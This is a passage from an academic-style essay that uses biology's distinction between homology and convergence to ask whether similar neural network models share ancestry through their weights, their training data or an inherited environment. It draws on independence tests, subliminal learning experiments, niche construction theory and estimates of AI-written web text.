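$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(y)-g(y_0)\bigr).$$

Now suppose that a second model, with its own $f'$ and $g'$, gives every output the same probability as the first model does, for every input. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. If the vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ point in $M$ independent directions, there are enough equations to solve for $f(x)$, and the solution is

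$$f(x) = A f'(x),$$

where $A$ is one fixed matrix for all inputs. The two representations are equal up to a linear map.

The theorem also assumes that the representations vary in $M$ independent directions, which makes the map reversible. Together the two assumptions form the "diversity condition". According to Nielsen and colleagues, GPT-2 easily meets this condition because it has about 50,000 possible output tokens and far fewer dimensions. The theorem covers only the final layer's representation.

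The theorem does not refer to the history of the two models. If both models learned the same distribution perfectly, their final representations would match even if their corpora had no document in common. Shared text is therefore not needed to explain such a match.

Real models fit their distribution only approximately, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that an approximate fit guarantees much less than an exact one. They measure the difference between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and gives little weight to outputs that are very unlikely under the first model. In their construction, the representations of inputs form one cluster per label, and the second model has the same clusters in a different order. Both models assign high probability to the same labels and differ only in how they rank the unlikely ones. As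 Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the vectors $g(y)$ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a linear measure of similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

They found something similar with image classifiers that had two-dimensional representations and were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their similarity score was only 0.55. Their predictions still differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the models were equally successful but not nearly identical. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten categories.

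In evolution, selection is weak on traits that hardly affect survival, so these traits can drift apart in separate lineages. Similarly, when a network is confident that an image shows a truck, the loss hardly depends on whether it ranks ship or horse second. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models that takes unlikely outputs into account, and prove that models close by this distance must have similar representations. In their tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

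Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, reaches a similarly conditional result for world models, the internal descriptions a system uses to predict how its surroundings respond to actions. He represents them as machines with hidden states. Without restrictions on the machines, some simple behaviour can be implemented in ways so different that no map between them even approximately preserves their structure. If the states are vectors that change by linear maps, the smallest machines for nearly identical behaviour do map onto a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. This matters for networks only if they contain such machines in nearly their smallest form.

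### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

The contravariance principle applies to networks that do the same task. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of when networks, brains or both should be alike, and comes close to stating the environment reading. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the German word for surroundings, for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans cannot, but they do not see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that artificial networks also have an Umwelt, which depends on their architecture, learning objective and training data. They call these factors "ecological constraints" and hold that two systems form similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. One analogy they draw is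 with the repeated, independent evolution of photoreceptors.

The view opposed to the Umwelt hypothesis, called Universality, is that all capable systems approach a single best representation of the world, so the remaining differences between them are errors. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, some systems will share some representations, and many differences will be adaptations to different circumstances.

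Bosch and colleagues draw much of their evidence from animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, compared with three in humans, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that serve as a compass for navigating by the stars. Experience also changes representations within a species. Learning to read creates a specialized region in the brain, and according to one study, a childhood spent playing Pokémon does too. Most conventionally trained artificial vision networks recognize objects largely by texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

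Defenders of Universality can accept that the differences in these cases are systematic, because their claim is about systems with enough capacity and data, and a moth has little of either. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations, which is plausible but untested. They also cite differences between networks that have the same data, objective and architecture but different random initializations. This supports their view less well, because these differences look more like accidents of history than adaptations to different circumstances.

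Bosch and colleagues attribute the similarity of current models to human-centred constraints. People took the photographs that vision models train on, mostly in places where people live, and chose the categories the models learn. Engineers also based features of the architectures, such as processing in successive layers, on ideas about the human brain. Researchers who find that dozens of such models agree may have sampled one small region of the possible environments, like a biologist who studied only Caribbean lizards.

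The hypothesis predicts that models trained under very different constraints will form separate clusters. Bosch and colleagues recommend testing this with data on smell or echolocation, data that represents the surroundings of other species, and less familiar architectures and objectives. If current models match human brains but not those of other animals, this would favour separate clusters over a universal representation. But Bosch and colleagues also allow that constraints that look different can overlap "on a deeper structural level". Almost any similarity could then count as a sign of overlap, unless researchers decide how much two systems' constraints overlap before measuring how similar the systems are.

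### Environments made by others

The human origin of these datasets also raises an objection to calling them an environment. A corpus is full of finished solutions, including proofs, recipes and translations, whereas a climate or a predator presents an organism only with a problem. A model that learns to translate from millions of translated sentences seems to have received the skill from translators rather than developed it under outside pressure.

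Hasson and colleagues count other people as part of the environment that a brain fits itself to. They write that a child learning to name objects, speak grammatically or read gets the solution from others, and so can quickly acquire knowledge that took generations to accumulate. But one could equally call this cultural inheritance, so the example does not settle which description is right.

Mimicry provides a better reply. The many insects and spiders that evolved to look like ants adapted to the finished body of another animal. If ants had a different shape, their mimics would too, just as the models' date for the bridge depends on what the careless writer put. In this sense, information has passed from the ants to the mimics. Yet biologists do not call a spider's ant-like waist homologous to an ant's, and they call the resemblance between two separately evolved mimics convergence. A trait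 can therefore copy something in the surroundings without making those surroundings an ancestor.

This reply weakens convergence as evidence about the world. Two ant-mimicking spiders are good evidence of what ants look like and what deceives predators, but not of the best shape for a spider. Similarly, two models that give the same wrong date for the bridge have converged on the date in the corpus rather than the true one.

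The objection still has some force for passages that a model can recite word for word. An animal that mimics an ant resembles it only on the outside, whereas a model can reproduce a whole poem, as a scribe does. The objection has less force for a skill that extends to new sentences, such as translation, because the corpus doesn't contain the mechanism for translating, just as it doesn't contain a French detector.

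### Selection without a population

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, the variants must differ in how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents. Ordinary training has no population, only a single network that changes step by step and leaves no offspring. The gradient also gives the direction of improvement in advance, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they help. Dittrich and Kinne write that representational strategies face "differential survival", but no network in a single training run dies while another reproduces, so "selection" may be only a figure of speech.

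One reply is that literal selection can also train a network. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* points out that a Darwinian process needs units that replicate, hereditary variation and selection, but no particular material. *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* describes a network trained this way. A program adds a random amount to every connection to make one variant, and subtracts the same amounts to make another. It runs the original and both variants on a stretch of 100 symbols, keeps whichever has the lowest loss, and repeats this until the network is accurate enough. This procedure has variation, selection and heredity, though with a population of only three.

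Its average effect is also close to that of ordinary training. If the random changes are small, the loss changes by nearly equal and opposite amounts in the two variants, so the program keeps the one that moves downhill. For changes drawn from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, the average step is approximately

$$-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert},$$

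which points in the same direction as a gradient step. Calculating the gradient gives the average result of this small contest without holding it. The corpus has the same role in both procedures, which is to determine the loss of each set of weights.

This shows that training can work like selection, but not that a training run corresponds to the history of a lineage. Two unrelated people who spend a summer outdoors both get a tan. Biologists would not call this convergent evolution, even though the same sun caused the likeness, because each person's skin only responded to its surroundings within one lifetime. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* compares the fitting of a visual system to its surroundings with natural selection, but a chick learns to see as an individual, within its own lifetime. If a training run is more like the chick's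 first weeks, the corpus is still an environment, but one in which an individual develops, and two models could be related only through their initial weights.

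## The case that ancestry runs through weights rather than data

If a training run is the early life of an individual rather than the history of a lineage, then a model's relatives are the models it shares copied weights with. Fine-tuning a model produces a descendant of it. Two models that were randomly initialized separately are unrelated, even if both learned from the same corpus, and they resemble each other the way strangers with the same upbringing do. One attraction of this view is that weights are literally copied, number by number, so an investigator can check whether copying happened.

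### How to test two models for common descent

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, give an exact definition of unrelated models. Their purpose is to trace where published models came from, for example to enforce licences, and they do not discuss homology. They treat training as a function $A$ that turns starting weights into finished weights, $\theta = A(\theta^0)$. The corpus, the order of the batches and every other choice belong to $A$, which they hold fixed, so only the starting weights are random. Two models are independent if their finished weights are statistically independent,

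$$\theta_1 \perp \theta_2,$$

and separate random starts guarantee this. Two models can therefore be independent even if they trained on the same data, or if one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

The test relies on the order of units within a layer. Swapping unit 5 and unit 900, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Neither random initialisation nor ordinary training favours a particular order, so a network could just as easily have ended up with any other. Fine-tuning, however, leaves each unit in its place. If unit 5 in one model resembles unit 5 in another, unit 900 resembles unit 900, and so on through thousands of units, both models almost certainly got their order from the same set of weights.

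In the simplest version of the test, Zhu and colleagues shuffle the units of one model 99 times and compare each shuffled copy with the other model. If the models are independent, the original order has a one in a hundred chance of giving the closest match. A faster version pairs up the most similar units of the two models and checks whether they come in the same order in both. The order of the units makes no difference to how the network performs, so by Darwin's rule about useless characters, a shared order is strong evidence of descent.

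Zhu and colleagues also checked that shared training data does not produce a positive result on the test. They trained two models with seven billion weights on the same corpus, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Four versions of the test, each applied at four points in training, gave p-values from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce.

The definition holds the data fixed, so this result cannot show that data is irrelevant to ancestry. If the definition treated the corpus as random too, two models trained on the same corpus would not be independent. Someone who learned that one model dates the bridge to 1907 could predict the other's answer, whatever weights the two models started from. Independence in Zhu and colleagues' sense rules out copied weights, but it does not make the two models' answers independent evidence.

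### What a family tree of models recovers

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama-7B. According to public documentation, these belong to six families, each descended from a model trained from scratch. Of the 210 pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all of them. Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2, was still recognizable after training on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

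Comparing the models' outputs did not recover the same families. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but two unrelated models had next-word probabilities closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were. One of the two was the original Llama, from the same company. A family tree built from outputs could therefore group unrelated models because they behave alike, like grouping dolphins with sharks. A tree built from weights shows which models were copied from which, and does not detect shared data.

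Some models have ancestors for only part of their weights. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from. Only some of StripedHyena's layers came from Mistral-7B. A single family tree cannot represent such cases, which a biologist might compare to bacteria that pick up genes from other lineages.

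### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model without that instruction, on 10,000 of these answers and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. When the teacher was told it loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one setting.

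Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass from teacher to student when the two had separate random starting weights. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

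A simple case shows the idea. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher have weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's on some input $x$. At the start this difference is approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. With learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is

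$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta,$$

and its component in the teacher's direction has the same sign as

$$\delta \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Under this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is. A student that started elsewhere would have a different matrix in place of the first $J$, and the result could then be negative. The argument gives only the direction of a small step, so it does not determine how much of a particular trait will pass to the student.

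Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Different models represent cats by different directions, so training on one model's numbers should do little to make another love cats. Consistent with this, pushing the model OLMo along its own directions for various traits made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written when given those traits.

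Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Another copy of the same base model improved at letter counting after training on those answers. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill but did not get it from the teacher's answers.

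Tang and colleagues have shown that a shared start is not required. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that it was, on the grounds that separately initialized networks do not develop the same links between biases and numbers. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers that shared different parts of the students' history, under many combinations of training settings. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the typical gain in the probability of naming that animal among the students that passed this test.

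| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: initialization, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: data order, but not initialization | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: initialization, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
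| OLMo: corpus, but not initialization | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

A copy of the same trained model was by far the best receiver in both families, as expected if ancestry runs through weights. But among the other OLMo results, sharing a corpus went with slightly more transfer than sharing an initialization, which fits that view less well. Tang and colleagues designed the experiment to detect transfer, not to rank the conditions, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

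Sharing the teacher's model also stopped being an advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Transmission through these probabilities is less surprising, because they include the probability of the animal's name even when the text never mentions it.

The effect is also fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. It disappeared entirely when they updated all the student's weights instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues got some transfer that way with a different optimizer.

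While checking their models, Tang and colleagues found that three published models, which were supposed to have separate random starts, had the same weights after the first training step as an older model, Pythia-160M. To confirm that the finished models descended from these weights, they examined rows of the weight table that belong to no token in the data. Training only shrinks these rows, so 143,000 steps later they still pointed in almost exactly their original direction. The rows preserved evidence of descent because they had no function, as is true of a broken vitamin C gene.

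Subliminal learning supports the weight-lineage reading less than it first seems to. The teacher acquired its preference for wolves after the two models had separated, and the student picked it up from the teacher's numbers, not from copied weights. A reading that allows heredity only through copied weights can't account for this. Bacteria are again a better comparison, since they can take up DNA from their neighbours and often incorporate it more readily when it comes from a close relative. Models can inherit traits through data, but how much they inherit depends partly on the weights they already have.

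### Unrelated models with the same upbringing

If separately initialized models are like unrelated people raised in the same environment, comparing many of them shows how similar that environment can make them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) studied 50 models trained on the same corpus, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size differed in their starting weights and in how the documents were divided into batches.

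The runs developed on much the same schedule. Information about grammar and meaning became easier to read from the models' activity after about 1,000 steps, and the amount of it had mostly levelled off by 10,000. In two of the largest models, however, loss suddenly rose and accuracy fell.

The models' individual answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions by Cohen's kappa,

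$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and chance agreement is 25%, this means that two models chose the same option 62.5% of the time. Such small models must often guess, which lowers agreement, so larger models reared alike may agree more.

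Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did the opposite experiment, giving networks with identical starting weights different early training. He trained pairs of small image-recognition networks on handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

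Of 20 pairs of networks, 16 reached nearly equal accuracy within 10,000 updates, but their representations still differed. Mutlu's measure of difference, one minus the average CKA of two layers, was 0.139, and the networks disagreed on about 3% of test images. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 updates, the difference was 0.190, so it showed no sign of fading. Simple classifiers could identify the digits almost equally well from either network's representations, so the two networks had arranged much the same information differently.

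The experiment used one easy dataset and a very small network. Mutlu also did not report how far apart networks with different starting weights would have been, so the result does not show how much the shared start contributed. It does suggest that the corpus alone does not fully describe a network's training, because the order of the examples can have a lasting effect.

A likeness due to a shared environment is neither homology nor convergence in the strict sense, because it wasn't inherited from a common ancestor and no lineage evolved it. Two strangers with tans, for example, inherited the ability to tan but not the tans themselves. On the weight-lineage reading, the French detectors in two separately initialized models are like the tans, and the architecture's capacity to learn from text is like the ability to tan.

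One weakness of the comparison is that a baby is born with a body that evolution shaped over millions of years, whereas a new network contains random numbers. One could therefore compare training on a large corpus to evolution, since both distil a great deal of experience into a system that can then learn quickly. A model's lifetime would then begin only with fine-tuning or the examples in a user's prompt. The original corpus would be an evolutionary environment, and similarities that arose from it could count as convergence.

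### A twin study for models

Twin researchers estimate how much of the variation in a trait comes from genes and how much from upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so researchers using the simplest method estimate the genetic share by doubling the difference between the two groups' correlations. Researchers could make a similar estimate more directly with neural networks, because they can give two models the same starting weights, the same corpus, both or neither.

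Suppose each model has a score on some trait, such as how readily it names 1907 as the year the bridge opened. The score is $z = W + D + E$, where $W$ comes from the starting weights, $D$ from the corpus and $E$ from everything else, such as the order of the batches. If the three parts are independent and the total variance is 1, the correlation between two models equals the variance of the parts they share. The correlations below are invented.

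| Pairs of models share | Correlation (invented) | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.30 | Weight lineage |
| Corpus only | 0.45 | Shared data |
| Both | 0.75 | The sum of the two |
| Neither | 0 | |

In this example, weight lineage accounts for 30% of the variance and shared data for 45%, leaving a remainder of 25%. If the correlation for pairs that share both had been 0.90 rather than 0.75, the sum of the two effects, the extra 0.15 would come from an interaction, such as a corpus affecting models differently depending on their starting weights.

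The meaning of the 30% depends on where the starting weights came from. If they were drawn at random, the share reflects only that draw. But weights, unlike genes, routinely pass on what an ancestor learned, so if they came from a trained model, some of the apparent inheritance is the effect of an older corpus.

This kind of split also explains only the differences between models, not their similarities. Genes build human legs, but genetic differences explain little of the variation in how many legs people have, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions are due to accidents. Similarly, if every corpus in the study contained plenty of French, differences between corpora might explain none of the variation in whether models can detect French, even though no model would have learned to do so without the French text. The twin method is therefore better suited to studying the date of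 the bridge than features that nearly all models share.

### Architecture as a further inheritance

Separately initialized transformers still share a design. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, treats this as heredity, in which engineers pass on components by citing earlier papers and reusing code. But a shared component need not be inherited, since he also lists 14 that different groups invented independently three to five times. Independence is hard to establish because the engineers may have read the same papers. When Spiro counted only inventions from different fields with no authors in common, his count for attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on other parts of its input, fell from five to four.

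A shared architecture can produce high alignment scores before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions with random weights, which had seen no training data, scored 0.864. The neighbour score also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that architecture gives models a common starting point and training drives them apart.

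Untrained networks can score highly because they have done so little to their inputs. Suppose that the rows of a matrix $Z$ describe the inputs, and that two networks multiply it by separate random matrices, giving $X = ZA$ and $Y = ZB$. If the random matrices have many columns, each network approximately preserves the distances between inputs, so that

$$XX^{\top} \approx a\,ZZ^{\top}, \qquad YY^{\top} \approx b\,ZZ^{\top}$$

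for some constants $a$ and $b$. CKA depends only on these two products and ignores scale, so it comes out close to 1. Real transformers are more complicated, but the example shows that two networks can agree because both still reflect the inputs they received. This would be a poor reason to call them relatives.

The figure for trained models also depends on which layers the average includes. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the trained models' middle layers, above the 0.864 for untrained models, but 0.000 for the layer that first turns tokens into vectors. They attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies. It could also mean that every prompt ended with the same token, because they recorded activity only at the last position, and that layer's output there would then have been the same for every prompt. Training may therefore make transformers more alike at some layers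 and less alike at others. Attributing a raw score of 0.6 or 0.9 to a shared corpus requires knowing what untrained copies would score on the same inputs and at the same layers.

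## The case that training data is an inherited environment

The readings described so far treat a corpus either as something models inherit or as an environment that shapes them. Organisms can also inherit their environment, because many of them change the places where they live and leave those places to their descendants. If a corpus is like one of those places, two models could adapt to it separately and their resemblance could still come from the people who wrote it.

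### Beaver dams and ecological inheritance

When beavers dam a stream, they create a pond, and the dam often outlasts them. Later generations grow up beside still water, where natural selection may favour different traits than it would beside a running stream. They inherit both their ancestors' genes and an environment their ancestors built. The biologist John Odling-Smee called building such environments "niche construction" and passing them on to later generations "ecological inheritance". He developed both ideas into a theory with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman.

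Biologists already accepted that genes for building good dams could spread because of the dams. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, add that a dam also changes selection on other beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, for as long as the dam and its lake persist. The change can also affect other species. Frogs that breed in a beaver pond live in a niche constructed by animals they don't descend from.

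The best-researched human example is dairy farming. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but farmers who kept cattle for milk created conditions that favoured genetic variants preserving it. Different variants spread in Europe and East Africa, so the ability evolved convergently, even though people in both regions had inherited herding from earlier herders. Laland and colleagues suggest that constructed niches may produce parallel evolution in independent lineages. Traits that evolve in an environment with a single origin are therefore not necessarily homologous.

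### Corpora as constructed niches

A training corpus is like a beaver pond, which one generation builds and later ones inherit. People made the corpus, it outlasts them, and it determines which weight changes lower a model's loss. In the bridge example, the wrong date came from one careless writer, but each model separately learned to repeat it. The ancestry reading accounts for the single origin and the environment reading accounts for the separate learning, while the inherited-environment reading accounts for both.

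*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) gives a similar account of where the text comes from, without discussing homology. It describes human language as a "Collective World Model" and each sentence in a corpus as a sample that depends on what a whole society has sensed and done. In this view, people first adapted their language to the world, and a language model then adapts to that language.

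Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, comes closest to holding the inherited-environment reading. He treats next-token prediction on a corpus as an ecology, but he also lists datasets, along with weights and architectures, among the things a new model can inherit from its predecessors. He describes models' effect on later corpora as niche construction.

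His main theorem explains how writers can limit what a model needs to learn. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $X$ the code that a model uses for it, $C$ the preceding text and $Y$ the next token. The lowest loss possible with that code is

$$L^{*} = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, X).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the state of the world. The second is the penalty for giving the same code to states that lead to different text. It is zero exactly when the model gives different codes to any two states that the training text distinguishes. If writers would have put 1907 whether the bridge opened in 1907 or 1911, a model can reach the lowest loss without distinguishing those states. French and English produce different text, so giving them the same code would incur a penalty.

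The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, which real training may not find. It also leaves open whether a corpus selects models or only shapes their development. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* separates these two roles, defining a selective niche as whatever determines the relative fitness of competing types in a population. Because a single training run has no such population, Dalla Riva classes training as development and applies selection only to whole models, which companies copy, fine-tune or abandon depending on how well they perform. A corpus would then be like the pond in which one beaver grows up, while benchmarks and customers do the selecting. This view is close to the weight-lineage reading, except that the environment in which a model develops is itself inherited.

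Some biologists doubt that niche construction needs a theory of its own. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, several critics and one advocate agree that standard evolutionary theory already allows for organisms modifying their environments. The critics see no reason why it could not yield the same predictions as niche construction theory. The advocate replies that biologists using the standard theory often fail to derive those predictions in practice. The same doubt applies to networks, because calling a corpus a constructed niche does not by itself predict how similar two models will be. It does direct attention to who built the corpus and whether its builders had a common source.

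### Developmental systems theory

Niche construction theory counts environments as part of inheritance but keeps a distinct role for genes, whereas developmental systems theory denies that genes have any special status as inheritance. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), the psychologist Susan Oyama argued that an organism's form arises only as genes interact with everything else that development requires, and that genes do not contain a plan of the organism. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray extended this argument to evolution in 1994. Griffiths and Hochman (2015), in *Developmental Systems Theory*, define an organism's developmental system as all the resources it needs to reproduce its life cycle.

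Chromosomes normally determine an embryo's sex in humans, and nest temperature determines it in alligators. Developmental systems theorists see no reason to say that the chromosome carries information about sex while the nest is only a background condition.

The same argument applies to training. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a model's true inheritance is its weights or its data, because the next generation of models needs both.

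One objection to counting everything that development requires as inherited is that organisms also require gravity and oxygen. By that standard, ichthyosaurs and dolphins both inherited the sea, and their flippers are products of a shared inheritance. Biologists would lose the distinction between common ancestry and common environment, which made those flippers good evidence about the demands of swimming. Similarly, every network needs electricity to train, but two models are not related just because they used the same power supply.

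In *The Extended Replicator* (1996), Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison accepted that organisms inherit more than genes, but restricted inheritance to resources that selection has shaped to carry information between generations, making offspring resemble their parents. Gravity doesn't qualify because it would be the same if no organism had ever lived. The bacteria that aphids pass to their offspring are a better candidate, since aphids have evolved ways of transmitting them and cannot thrive without them.

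Much of a typical corpus would pass a version of this test. People write encyclopedias and manuals to inform readers, and editors correct or discard texts that do it badly. The date 1907 would count as inherited, as a faulty gene does, because its sentence was meant to convey when the bridge opened. By contrast, someone photographing a cow does not choose the grass to teach anyone what cows look like, so a vision model that recognizes cows by grass has picked up an accident of its surroundings.

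The French detector is harder to classify. Few writers choose their words to show that a passage is in French, which suggests that the cues are by-products of writing about something else. But French passes from speaker to speaker, and its conventions survive partly because they help people understand one another. The test also includes whom the information was for. People wrote most older web pages for other people, so if the intended recipient matters, those pages are to a language model what the beaver pond is to the frogs.

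### Eyes and limbs built with inherited genes

Biology has a mixed case too, called deep homology, in which separately evolved organs depend on inherited genes. *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 1997) introduced the term to describe the limbs of insects and vertebrates. A fly's leg has an external skeleton and a mouse's an internal one, and their last common ancestor probably had neither kind of leg, yet related genes guide the development of both. According to the news article *Cuttlefish Arms Are Not So Different From Yours*, Shubin and colleagues speculated that flies and vertebrates had inherited a network of such genes from a common ancestor.

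In *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009), they added the examples of eyes and beetle horns. In each case, they argued, the new structure arose through changes to regulatory circuits that early animals already had. A regulatory gene switches other genes on or off, so one circuit can help to build very different organs. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory activated a mouse gene for eye development in parts of fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae. The flies grew extra eyes there, which were compound fly eyes, not mouse eyes. The inherited gene could start eye development in either animal, but the rest of the fly's machinery determined the kind of eye.

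The closest counterpart in networks is a pair of models fine-tuned from the same original. Suppose two companies separately teach copies of one language model to sort legal documents, and both copies use features for dates and names that the original already had. The sorting skill arose twice, so it is convergent, but both models inherited the features it uses.

Two separately initialized models fit this pattern less well, because they have no common ancestor containing a circuit that each could modify. A shared architecture is a poor substitute, since it helps build every feature in the network rather than switching on one kind. The corpus is an even weaker candidate because it acts on the network from outside, whereas an eye gene acts from inside the embryo's cells.

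### Text as a route of descent between models

Data can also carry descent from one model to another, much as bacteria pick up genes from other lineages. Bacteria can take up loose DNA or receive it from a virus or by direct contact with another cell, all of which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. A gene for antibiotic resistance can spread this way between distantly related species, and biologists still count its copies as homologous because they descend from one original.

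Developers can deliberately pass on a training environment through distillation, in which they train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models fine-tuned from Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its larger model R1. The small models got their starting weights from Alibaba or Meta and much of their reasoning style from DeepSeek, so a family tree based only on copied weights would omit DeepSeek's contribution.

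Dalla Riva classifies distillation as reproduction and uses "horizontal transfer" for designs, such as attention, that spread from one laboratory to another. In his terms, DeepSeek's small models would have two parents. Either description allows one model to descend from another without copying its weights, but the comparison with genes is loose. A bacterium that takes up a resistance gene receives a sequence its own cell can use, whereas a student model receives only outputs and must develop its own way of producing similar ones. What it acquires from them may also depend on its existing weights, as subliminal learning shows.

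Descent through data can also be accidental. A model that learned the wrong date for the bridge may repeat it in a travel guide. If a later developer downloads the guide and trains a new model on it, the earlier model may be one source of the new model's error.

Several groups have estimated how much of the web was written or edited by AI models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied detection software to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and used labelled texts and pages from before 2022 to correct for the software's mistakes. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a single detector without such a correction. The marketing firm Graphite counted only new articles, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

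| What was counted | Share with AI-written text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language web pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages in the same July sample published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
| New English-language articles since early 2025 | About half | Axios |

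The first two figures differ widely although both cover old and new pages. Language does not explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Their correction for missed cases may account for some of the gap. They found that the share of AI text was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025. The share was 11.6% on the sites that other sites link to most and 27.5% on the least connected. Developers filter web pages heavily, so none of these figures gives the share in an actual training corpus.

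Developers also add model-written text on purpose. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for a model that trained on 17 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens came from rewriting web content, for instance as questions and answers. The facts in a rewritten passage may come from a person and the wording from a model, so the two can have different ancestors.

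*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. One model trained on it declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things outside those articles, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. The makers of such a corpus can choose which behaviour to pass on. SYNTH meets Sterelny, Smith and Dickison's condition more clearly than most web pages do, because its makers shaped it to carry information to models.

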